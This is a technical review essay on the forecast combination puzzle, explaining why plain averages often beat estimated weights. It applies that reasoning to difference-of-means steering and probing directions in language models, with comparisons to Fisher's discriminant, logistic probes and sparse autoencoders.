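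Smith and Wallis also supported the common advice to ignore the correlations between errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its own mean squared error. In the worked example, this gives a weight of 1.21 / 2.21, or about 0.548. This is not the optimal weight, but it still achieves three quarters of the possible gain. It is also easier to estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, it beats the plain average after fewer than 30 past errors, instead of 82. Bates and Granger had suggested the same shortcut, and Wang and colleagues describe two larger studies, from 1974 and 1983, in which ignoring correlations also worked better than estimating them.

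### Weights that vary with the data

Bates and Granger's derivation treats the weight as a fixed number. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) treats it as an uncertain estimate and shows that combining two unbiased forecasts can then produce a biased one.

Suppose the true value is 100. Half the time, the forecasts are 102 and 98 and the estimated weight on the first is 0.6. The other half of the time, they are 98 and 102 and the weight is 0.4. Each forecast averages 100 and the weight averages 0.5, but the combination is 100.4 in both cases. This bias of 0.4 arises because the weight tends to be high when the first forecast is high. It equals the covariance between the weight and the first forecast minus the second.

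The other consequence is extra variance. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the extra variance is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the gap, as in the table. This may make the combination less accurate than the plain average, or even than one of the original forecasts.

Claeskens and colleagues measured these effects in a million simulated series, using 30 observations to estimate each weight. The bias was negligible in every setting, so nearly all the added error came from the extra variance. When the two forecasts were about equally good, combining them with the estimated optimal weight gave an error variance 3 to 4% higher than the plain average did. Elliott and Liao's rule predicts about 1/30, or 3.3%.

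When one forecast was much better than the other, the estimated optimal weight beat the plain average. In the setting most favourable to estimated weights, the plain average had an error variance of 2.71 and the estimated optimal weight 2.28, a reduction of about 16%. The weight that ignored the correlation did almost as well, at 2.32. Estimating weights from 30 observations can therefore help when the best weights are far enough from equal.

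### How much there is to gain

A 3% loss of accuracy from estimating the weights would not matter if optimal weights usually improved accuracy by 20%. Elliott and Liao therefore asked how large the possible gain is with realistic forecasts. They used predictions of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968, and formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters of predictions in common. On new data, the plain average beat estimated optimal weights in about half the groups. Many of the same people appear in multiple groups, so this is much weaker evidence than 6,648 independent tests would provide.

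The forecasters had similar accuracy and positively correlated errors, so there was little to gain from unequal weights. Every forecast also has some error from events nobody could have predicted, which no choice of weights can reduce.

Elliott and Liao generated random sets of correlations to see how often optimal weights could greatly improve on a plain average. They kept the forecasts equally accurate, the correlations positive and the optimal weights non-negative. The loss from using the plain average was usually below 5%. Estimating the weights for seven forecasts from 100 past observations causes a loss of about 6%, which is larger than the possible gain in nearly all the sets. With 200 observations the loss is 3%, still larger than the possible gain in more than 90% of the sets.

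Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. This happens when all the forecasts have the same variance and the same correlation with each other, but it can also happen with unequal correlations. For example, suppose four forecasts each have a variance of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with two of the others and 0.3 with the third. Every row then adds up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.5, so no other weights beat the plain average. Feng and colleagues call this condition the "Golden Criterion" and describe it as missing from earlier work, although Elliott and Liao cite a 2016 textbook for it.

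Elliott and Liao also found that, under their restrictions, the plain average does worst when a few forecasts have unrelated errors and the rest are nearly copies of one another. If six of eight forecasts are near copies, the plain average gives three quarters of the weight to what is almost a single forecast. The best solution is to drop the six near copies and average the other two.

They turned this into a method that tries every subset of at least three forecasts and averages the subset with the best past record. The table shows its error in simulations with eight forecasts and 100 past observations.

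| Forecasts worth keeping | Plain average of all eight | Estimated optimal weights | Average of the best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Choosing a subset of the forecasts helped a lot when most of them were redundant. When only one was redundant, searching for a subset did more harm than good, because the subset with the best past record was often the wrong one.

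### Outdated records and selected forecasts

More data should eventually reduce estimation error, but only if the old data is still relevant. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) simulated a series of 150 values whose underlying pattern changed after the 50th and 100th. It compared the plain average with weights fitted by regression and with AFTER, a method that shifts weight towards the forecasts with the best records and aims only to match the best single forecast.

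When the methods used the whole history, the error of regression weights was 2.6% higher than the plain average's, and AFTER's was 4.7% higher. When they used only the latest 20 values, AFTER's error was 4.8% lower than the average's, but regression's was 64% higher. Discarding old data removes outdated information but leaves less data to estimate from, and regression weights are more sensitive to this because their target is harder to reach.

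Qian and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, a single forecast is already about as good as possible, so a combination can at best match it. In the other, each forecast contains different information, so a combination can beat them all. Matching the best forecast requires much less data than finding the best weights. A method designed for one situation can lose to a plain average in the other, which makes sophisticated methods look worse than they are.

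The usual requirement that weights add up to 1 can also rule out a better forecast. Suppose an ice-cream shop normally sells 100 cones a day, and hot weather and public holidays each add 10. For a hot holiday, a forecast based only on the weather predicts 110, and so does one based only on the calendar. Any weights that add up to 1 give 110, but the right answer is 120 because both effects apply. In a simulation of this kind, regression without the requirement beat the plain average when the data had a strong pattern and lost when the pattern was weak.

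Published comparisons may also favour the plain average because researchers often remove poor forecasts before combining the rest. Qian and colleagues simulated this by building 20 models and combining only the best-performing ones. When they kept the top 10%, the plain average and AFTER were almost equally accurate. When they kept the top 80%, AFTER's error was 2.6 to 5.5% lower than the average's, depending on the setting. Regression weights did worse than the average throughout, by up to 16%. The plain average therefore depends on a good choice of forecasts, which can be as hard to make as estimating weights.

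They also suspect publication bias, because a paper is more interesting when a plain average beats a complex method than when it loses, but they give no direct evidence of this. Selection could also favor complex methods. Wang and colleagues found that studies in which neural networks combined forecasts better than a plain average each used fewer than ten time series, which may have been chosen to give that result.

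### Tests that miss real gains

Even when estimated weights are better than equal weights, a standard statistical test may not detect the difference. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They fitted the models and the weights on half of each series, then compared the combined forecast with an equal-weight average on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the advantage of the optimal weights less than half the time.

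Accuracy changes very little near the best weight, and the standard test is based on the wrong distribution for such small differences. Frazier and colleagues devised a corrected test. In a simulation with a small real advantage and 5,000 observations, the corrected test detected the advantage 65% of the time using squared error, compared with 1% for the standard test.

Frazier and colleagues also proposed fitting the models and the weights together, so that each model could make up for the other's weaknesses. Researchers normally fit each model separately and then choose the weights. They tested the joint fit on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and scored the forecasts by the log of the probability they gave to the actual returns. Equal weights scored 3.3481, optimal weights chosen in the usual way 3.3459, and the joint fit 3.3596. The joint fit's advantage was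 statistically significant.

With enough data, joint fitting provably beats the plain average except in special cases. But it requires access to the models, so nobody can apply it to a survey of human forecasters. It also requires estimating more quantities at once, and the guarantee is for very large samples, so it is little help with 40 observations.

### Which explanations compete?

Smith and Wallis, like Claeskens and colleagues, examine the error added by estimating weights. Elliott and Liao examine the gain from optimal weights, which must exceed that error if the estimated weights are to beat a plain average. Screening out the worst forecasts first reduces the possible gain, because the remaining forecasts are similar in accuracy and the best weights are closer to equal.

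Estimation error and changing patterns can occur together, but they imply different advice. A longer record should help if estimation error is the only problem, but it may make the weights worse if the pattern has changed. Forecasters can check this by adding older data and seeing whether accuracy improves.

Weak tests can explain why researchers fail to find a gain from optimal weights, but not why those weights do much worse than a plain average. Qian and colleagues found such a gap in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where regression weights for 13 or 14 forecasters had squared errors 64 to 117% higher than the plain average. Estimation error is a much better explanation for a gap that large.

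Researchers disagree mainly about how general the puzzle is. Frazier and colleagues attribute it entirely to fitting models and weights in separate steps. Elliott and Liao take the forecasts as given, as does anyone who buys forecasts or collects them in a survey. These users can't fit the models and weights together, and they still face a trade-off between the error from estimating weights and the gain from using them. Qian and colleagues object to recommending the plain average widely, because one very bad forecast can ruin it.

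### Equal weights in regression

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar case in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes looked at predictions based on several facts about a person, such as test scores and grades. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes instead put the predictors on the same scale, used judgement to decide whether each should count for or against, and added them up with equal weights.

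Equal-weight predictions of how teachers would later rate graduate students had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual ratings. Regression weights reached only 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit them. But regression did better at distinguishing two kinds of psychiatric diagnosis, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. That dataset had 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights well.

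Equal weights often lose little accuracy because different weighted sums of related predictors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two predictors on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, and the first should count twice as much as the second. The correctly weighted sum and the equal-weight sum then have a correlation of 0.98. The sign of each weight matters far more than its exact size. If the two weights should be equal in size but opposite in sign, adding the predictors with the same sign gives a sum that has no correlation with the correct one.

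Combining predictors with Dawes's method is a different problem from averaging forecasts. Forecasts in a combination all estimate the same quantity, so they share a scale and a direction, but predictors may not. Dawes's method works only when someone already knows whether each predictor rises or falls with the outcome.

### When estimated or shrunken weights win

Estimated weights are most likely to beat a plain average when there are few forecasts, a long and stable record, and large differences in quality. High correlations can also help. If the correlation in the worked example were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the optimal weights would be 1.375 and −0.375. The negative weight cancels some of the error the two forecasts share. The error variance would be 0.983, compared with 1.075 for the plain average, and this gain would outweigh the error added by estimating the weights after only about a dozen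 past errors.

Elliott and Liao's simulations show the same effect. With seven equally accurate forecasts and 100 past observations, estimated weights had about 5% higher error than the plain average when the optimal weights were all non-negative, and about 5% lower error when the simulations allowed negative optimal weights.

A forecaster can also compromise by moving the estimated weights part of the way towards equality, which statisticians call shrinkage:

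final weight = λ × (equal weight) + (1 − λ) × (estimated weight)

In the original example with 20 past errors, the best value of λ is about 0.80. The expected error variance is then 0.826, slightly better than the plain average's 0.828 and much better than the estimated weight's 0.858. With 82 past errors, the best λ is 0.5 and the error variance is 0.823. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the best λ. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it too, which reduces the already small gain.

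Forecasters can choose how much to shrink in several ways. A Bayesian method from 1986 starts with an assumed covariance matrix and treats it as if it came from a set number of past observations, so real data gradually outweighs it. Another method penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) explains why this favours equal weights when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5, while the squares of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 0.68. A penalty on the absolute values would have no effect, because they always add up to 1.

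Feng and colleagues estimate weights on one period and choose λ on a later one. They used 13 economic and financial indicators to forecast how much US shares would return above Treasury bills between 1996 and 2019. One month ahead, the shrunken weights had a squared error up to 5.4% lower than a forecast of the historical average return. Equal weights and estimated optimal weights both did worse than the historical average. The best λ was close to 1 at this horizon but fell at longer ones. At 12 and 24 months, other versions of the optimised weights were more accurate. When the researchers extended the data to 2024, the shrunken weights kept their one-month advantage, but the gains were smaller.

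Qian and colleagues avoid choosing a single λ by treating the plain average as one more forecast. They combine the forecasts in three ways (the plain average, AFTER and regression), then use AFTER to combine the three results. On data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, AFTER alone ranged from 10% better than the plain average to 13% worse, depending on the economic variable and on how they filled in missing forecasts. The two-stage method ranged from 10% better to 3% worse.

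## Does estimation error also explain the strength of difference-of-means?

Estimation error only partly explains the strength of difference-of-means. Finding the optimal weights for combining forecasts requires estimating a covariance matrix and inverting it, and so does finding the best linear classifier. Difference-of-means skips this step, much as a plain average of forecasts does, which gives it a large advantage on small datasets over a classifier that estimates every correlation. The argument is weaker for logistic-regression probes, which can limit estimation error in other ways. It is weaker still for steering and explains little about SAEs. Applying the forecasting argument to activations is also an inference, because researchers who study probes and steering do not appear to have made the connection.

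### The best linear classifier

Suppose the activations with a concept and those without it both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. If the two groups are equally common, the best classifier assigns an activation x to whichever group gives it the higher probability density. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is:

½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁)

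Both terms contain ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. The rest simplifies to a weighted sum of the numbers in x, measured from the midpoint m between the two means:

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)

A positive result means that the concept is more likely to be present. The best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is Fisher's linear discriminant. Difference-of-means leaves out Σ⁻¹, which amounts to treating Σ as the identity matrix, as if every number varied equally and no two were correlated.

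The two directions can agree even when Σ is not the identity. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the directions coincide exactly when the mean difference is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that multiplying it by Σ changes its length but not its direction. Otherwise, the cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is at least Σ's smallest variance divided by its largest.

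In the earlier example with a mean difference of (3, 1), variances of 4 and 1 would give a cosine of 0.82, well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.25. But if the largest variance were 1,000 times the smallest, the guaranteed minimum would be only 0.001. The proof therefore guarantees little about real activations unless their variances are fairly similar in every direction.

### Millions of numbers from 144 examples

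For Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference consists of 2,304 numbers. The covariance matrix has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 = 2,655,360 distinct entries. With one activation from each of AxBench's 144 examples, a researcher has about 332,000 measurements, or one for every eight entries in the covariance matrix.

The resulting covariance estimate has no inverse. After we subtract the two group averages, the 144 activations can vary in at most 142 directions. The estimated variance is therefore zero in the other 2,162 directions, and Fisher's formula would require dividing by those zeros.

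Using every token in each text provides more activations, but tokens from the same text share a topic and a style, so each adds less information than a token from a new text would. If the activations of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of r, then k tokens give as much information about an average as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.8 independent tokens per text. 72 texts would then provide 7,200 activations but only as much information as about 346 independent ones.

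Errors in the estimated covariance still reduce the separation between the groups substantially, even when there are enough examples to invert the matrix. Separation is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within each group. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives a formula in which estimating the covariance multiplies the separation by √(1 − γ), where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Errors in the estimated means reduce the separation further.

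| Independent examples, for 2,304 dimensions | γ | Separation left after estimating the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.9 | 32% |
| 4,608 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 23,040 | 0.1 | 95% |

### Why ignoring correlations can help

Researchers classifying image textures and gene data had noticed that methods that ignore correlations often beat methods that estimate them. Bickel and Levina explained why in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (2004) by comparing Fisher's rule with the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which estimates each variable's variance but sets every correlation to zero. They calculated each rule's highest error rate over a wide range of possible means and covariance matrices.

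As the ratio of variables to training examples grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. When the estimated matrix has no inverse, Bickel and Levina use a substitute that keeps only the directions in which the training examples vary. Those directions miss most of the mean difference. In the simplest case, 142 of 2,304 directions would capture about 6% of the difference's squared length.

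The worst-case error of the independence rule has a limit that depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance across all directions after rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. If the groups are far enough apart that a perfect classifier would misclassify 2.3% of cases, the limit is 2.3% when K is 1, 5.5% when K is 4, and 24% when K is 30. Typical results should be better than these worst cases. In a leukaemia dataset where K was about 30, the independence rule did much better than Fisher's rule.

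Ignoring correlations can also fail badly. If every pair of variables has the same positive correlation, K grows with the number of variables, and the worst-case error of the independence rule rises to 50% too. With 2,304 variables and a correlation of 0.1, K is 257. Something similar could happen if a shared influence, such as the length of the text, moved many of the numbers in an activation together.

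The theorem does not quite apply to difference-of-means, which ignores the variances as well as the correlations. Bickel and Levina also assume that the variables come in a known order and that the groups' means approach zero later in that order. This lets them estimate the means accurately even when variables outnumber examples. The numbers in an activation have no such order, so difference-of-means accumulates estimation errors across all 2,304 of them.

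### How noisy is difference-of-means?

Suppose an activation has 2,304 numbers that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the true mean difference has a length of 8. With n examples in each group, each number in the estimated difference has an error variance of 2/n, so the squared length of the error is about 2,304 × 2/n. With 72 examples per group, that is 64, the same as the squared length of the true difference.

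In so many dimensions, a random error is almost always nearly perpendicular to the true direction. The estimated difference therefore has a length of about √(64 + 64) = 11.3, and its cosine with the true direction is 8 / 11.3, or 0.71.

| Examples per group | Squared length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 384 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 72 | 64 | 0.71 | Above 0.999 |
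| 720 | 6.4 | 0.95 | Above 0.999 |

Estimation error barely affects detection, because the groups are so far apart that even a poor direction separates them. It can affect steering more. With 72 examples per group, adding the estimated difference moves an activation 8 units in the intended direction and 8 units in unrelated directions. The harm depends on how the model responds to the unrelated movement.

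The same noise makes training data misleading. If two groups of 72 examples each did not truly differ, the estimated difference would still have a length of about 8. Along that direction, the two groups of training examples would appear eight standard deviations apart, but new examples would show no separation.

Real activations do not have equal, independent noise, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem but do not predict results for any particular model. Noise concentrated in a few directions could do more or less damage, depending on whether the model is sensitive to those directions.

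### Probes can limit the same error

Uncorrected Fisher's rule is easy to beat. Statisticians usually add a penalty λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, which gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The new matrix always has an inverse. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) shows that the penalty also reduces the sharp rise in errors that otherwise occurs when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples.

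With λ at zero, the method is Fisher's rule. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* shows that as λ grows without limit, the direction becomes the plain mean difference. In the example with a mean difference of (3, 1) and variances of 4 and 1, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 0.75 without a penalty, 1.2 with λ = 1 and 2.4 with λ = 10, and it approaches 3 as λ grows. The method should therefore match or beat difference-of-means at classification, apart from error in choosing λ. Forecasters face the same problem when they decide how far to shrink estimated weights towards equality.

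Logistic regression can use a similar penalty. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) finds that penalties can make both logistic regression and Fisher's rule more accurate when examples are limited, because they can reduce error from noise more than they add error from bias.

Stopping the fitting early can have a similar effect. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the first step of fitting a classifier points close to the mean difference. If all the weights start at zero, logistic regression gives every example a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step is then proportional to the mean difference. Later steps may move away from that direction, especially when there are few examples.

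These ways of limiting estimation error help explain why difference-of-means and the linear probe had almost the same detection AUROC in AxBench. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also trained both kinds of probe on the same data, then tested them on medical questions written in different styles. The gaps were small for all styles but one, where difference-of-means was better on all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC. The logistic probe may have relied on details of the training questions that did not carry over to that style. A much larger training set of the same kind might contain the same details, so this would not necessarily be estimation error.

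### Does a better estimate steer better?

If noise were the main reason that steering vectors fail, more precise vectors should work better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides evidence from 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 pairs of answers per dataset and tested them on 500 other questions. The vectors worked on average, but about a third of answers moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

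Braun measured the separation between positive and negative activations along the steering direction using d′, which is the gap between the two groups' averages along that direction divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. On datasets with a higher d′, steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way. The differences between paired activations also pointed in more similar directions.

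Noise in the vectors was not the main problem. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one computed from 500. The 100 pairs were among the 500, which slightly inflates the agreement. Under a simple model with independent noise, an observed cosine of 0.9 would mean that the 100-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited data would give, and a 250-pair vector would reach 0.94. These vectors were more precise than the one in the worked example, partly because the two answers in each pair shared a question, so much of the irrelevant variation cancelled.

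Braun also tried training prompts that added an instruction or worked examples. When the prompts had instructions but no prefilled answer, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets. These vectors were far more stable but did not clearly steer better. Cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt were as low as 0.07, yet the vectors performed similarly on average. More data from one kind of prompt can produce a very precise estimate of that prompt's direction without finding the direction that best controls behaviour.

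As a check, Braun also measured separation along Fisher's direction and found that it did not correlate significantly with separation along the difference-of-means. Braun suggests that this reflects the complex shape of the groups. Overfitting is another likely reason, because Braun trained each classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on those same activations. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can normally separate 1,000 points perfectly even if the labels are random.

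*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ because researchers can calculate it at every layer from activations they already have. This is convenient for choosing a layer, but separation on the training examples can look large by chance. Calculating d′ on activations that were not used to set the direction would be safer.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested a related measure on six models and 38 datasets. This signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the total variances of the positive and negative activations. It correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer rose as steering strength increased. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio's rank correlation with the cosine between the estimated and true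 directions was 0.91.

The synthetic result closely matches the formula for averaging noisy examples. In the earlier model of independent noise, the cosine is 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × ratio)), where n is the number of examples per group and the ratio is calculated from the true mean difference. With a true length of 8 and 2,304 dimensions, the ratio is 8² / (2 × 2,304), or 1/72. With 72 examples per group, n × ratio is 1 and the cosine is 0.71, as before.

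The correlation with steerability in real models is harder to interpret. A larger mean difference is easier to estimate, but it also changes the activations more at the same steering strength, unless researchers first scale all the vectors to the same length. The results could partly reflect the size of that change. Bhattarai and Alhanai also acknowledge that an unknown third factor could affect both measures, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

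### When one direction is not enough

Some errors do not shrink with more data. Suppose half the questions need a push along (1, 0) and the other half need a push along (0, 1). The average direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, however many examples we collect. The case with 72 noisy examples per group had the same cosine, but more data would have raised it.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two problems apart. Rank-1 steering means steering with a single direction. For each of 20 concepts, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences at each layer. They then calculated what they call granularity, which is the average cosine between differences from the same question divided by the average cosine between all differences. A value near 1 means that the direction is much the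 same for every question.

Concepts with higher granularity had lower best steering scores (a correlation of −0.46) and took longer to tune. Removing inconsistent prompts or limiting the influence of unusually large differences helped mainly when granularity was low. The correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained, but it supports the view that disagreement between questions is a different problem from noise in an average.

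Differences from the same question are also not independent when granularity is high, so 500 differences from 100 questions can be much less informative than 500 from separate questions. A researcher in this position would usually learn more by adding questions than by writing more prompts for the old ones.

The choice of layer can make a single direction look worse than it is. Robertson and colleagues searched 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. When they limited the search to the 15 layers where the differences agreed best, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found. The best score barely changed on average, but the limit clearly hurt results in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept. Benchmarks that use one layer for every concept may therefore underestimate how well some steering vectors work, for reasons unrelated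 to estimation error.

### Should steering use the covariance at all?

For steering, difference-of-means may be the right target and not merely a convenient approximation. Im and Li ask which constant vector v, added to each negative activation, brings it closest on average to its paired positive activation. They measure closeness by the squared distance:

average of ‖positive − negative − v‖²

The best v is the mean difference, for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. This holds for any distributions with finite means. Weighting some directions more heavily in the distance would not change the answer, so the best v does not depend on the covariance matrix. With unlimited data, the best v by this standard is still the mean difference, whereas the best classifier uses Fisher's direction.

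Im and Li then compared steering methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model gave the desired answer an average probability of 71% with difference-of-means, 56% with a classifier's direction and 53% with the first principal component of the differences. Difference-of-means did best on all seven behaviours. Im and Li chose the steering strength on separate data, but they tried strengths only up to 3. They note that a classifier's vector can be much too short, so a wider range of strengths might have reduced the gap.

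Pham and colleagues steered two models with difference-of-means and with Fisher's direction, using 128 examples per group. Difference-of-means did better overall, and Fisher's direction had almost no effect in some settings. They think this is because estimating the covariance requires many more examples. That is plausible, since their penalty was only 0.0001, and a much larger one would have moved Fisher's direction towards difference-of-means.

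However, Im and Li's theorem suggests that a perfect covariance estimate might not have helped either. Testing the two explanations would require steering with Fisher directions estimated from increasingly large datasets. If estimation error were the cause, the gap between these directions and difference-of-means should close as the datasets grow. In SteerScope, difference-of-means had a larger lead over the linear probe with 144 examples than with 24, which is weak evidence against estimation error. But 144 is still small compared with the number of dimensions, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

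The theorem is also limited because an activation close to the positive examples does not necessarily produce the desired text, and a constant shift may be the wrong kind of change. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) shows how the best direction depends on the goal, using a neural network that generates data about particle pairs. Neither difference-of-means nor Fisher's direction was the best choice for shifting one group of pairs while leaving the rest alone. Difference-of-means uses only the average response, so large responses in opposite directions can cancel. Fisher's direction keeps the responses of the other pairs similar, but those pairs can still all shift together. In language models, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) constructs steering directions using covariance in a different way.

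### How far the forecasting analogy goes

The analogy is strongest for the error introduced by estimating a covariance matrix. Optimal forecast weights are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix multiplied by a vector of ones, and the best classifier's weights are the inverse covariance matrix multiplied by the mean difference. The matrix has 28 distinct entries for seven forecasts and about 2.66 million for Gemma-2-2B. *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) notes that statisticians have applied similar corrections to covariance estimates for classifiers and for investment portfolios.

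The two simple methods are also optimal under the same kind of condition. Equal forecast weights are best when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, meaning the vector of ones is an eigenvector. Pham and colleagues' condition is the same, except that the mean difference must be the eigenvector.

But the forecast combination puzzle also arises because the best weights are usually close to equal, which leaves little to gain from optimal weights. We have no comparable reason to expect the covariance matrix of activations to be close to the identity. If it is far from the identity, a well-regularised classifier could improve on difference-of-means by much more than optimal weights improve on equal ones.

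A plain average of forecasts also has no weights to estimate, while difference-of-means has to estimate 2,304 numbers. Difference-of-means is more like weighting each forecast by its own past accuracy, which ignores correlations between forecasts but still uses data. Among steering methods, a prompt is closer to the plain average because it needs no examples.

Steering also differs from forecasting in how success is measured. Forecasters usually judge a combined forecast by its squared error, which is also what they minimise when estimating the weights. Researchers compute a steering vector from activations but judge it by the text the model generates. A vector can estimate the mean difference accurately and still have little effect on that text.

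Estimation error predicts that methods with more parameters to fit gain more from extra data. Some of SteerScope's results agree with this. On the larger model, for example, LoRA lost to difference-of-means with 24 examples but beat it with 144. But estimation error cannot explain why ReFT-r1, which also learns one direction, steered so much better than difference-of-means from the same 144 examples in AxBench. ReFT-r1's advantage more likely comes from training on the model's output, which difference-of-means does not use.

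### Why sparse autoencoders are a different case

Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, so a lack of training text is unlikely to explain why SAE features perform worse than a difference-of-means vector computed from 144 examples. A more likely reason is that SAEs are trained without information about which concept a researcher will later want.

Label quality explains much of difference-of-means' advantage in detection. In AxBench, choosing features with labelled examples instead of written descriptions closed most of the gap.

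Using labels to choose a feature also introduces some estimation error, because the feature that ranks first out of 16,000 on 144 examples may do so by luck. The effect is probably small. If none of the features were related to the concept, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance, assuming that the features were independent and rarely gave tied scores. A good feature scores far higher than that, so luck would mostly affect the choice between features that were already useful.

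SAE reconstructions also lose information, which probably explains why the Google DeepMind team's linear probe did worse on them than on the original activations. More labelled examples might help a probe make better use of a reconstruction, but neither more nor better labels could restore what the SAE left out.

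## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to steer it?

In AxBench, the linear probe came within 0.002 of the best detection score but scored only 0.098 out of 2 for steering. Estimation error can't fully explain this, because the probe detected concepts well in new text. More likely, detection and steering need different directions. A good detector must cancel out whatever else varies in the activations, so its weights may not point in the direction the concept moves an activation. Whether adding those weights steers the model depends on how later layers use the activation. The limited evidence on that mostly favours difference-of-means.

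### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers faced the same problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements, as a linear probe does. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity needs a good filter. But a filter can put large weights on places unrelated to the signal, so a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

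Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept's signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Noise here means anything unrelated to the concept, such as the length of the text. The signal is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the noise can be 3, −3 or 0.

| Noise | With the concept | Without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |
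| −3 | (−1, −3) | (−3, −3) |
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). It scores every positive example 2 and every negative example 0, for an AUROC of 1. The difference-of-means direction is (2, 0). It gives the second number no weight, so it can't remove the noise, and its AUROC is only 0.67.

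Suppose we want to steer (0, 0), which lacks the concept. Adding the difference-of-means gives (2, 0), exactly what the concept looks like with the same noise. Adding the detector's weights instead gives (1, −1), which lowers the second number even though the concept has no effect on it. If that number tracked the length of the text, lowering it would also disturb whatever later layers compute from length.

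Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the matching pattern, up to a scale factor. In the example, the two numbers have variances of 7 and 6 and a covariance of 6. Multiplying (1, −1) by that matrix gives (7 − 6, 6 − 6) = (1, 0), the direction of the difference-of-means. Multiplying Fisher's linear discriminant by the covariance matrix always gives this direction, so difference-of-means is the pattern for the best linear classifier under Fisher's assumptions.

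A classifier's weights can differ greatly from the true pattern. In a simulation with 64 measurements, logistic-regression weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalties on the weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised it to at least 0.96.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in image classifiers by adding a concept to a picture, such as a date stamped onto a photograph of skin, and measuring how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference-of-means direction was closer to the true change than the linear classifier's weights were, although the linear classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

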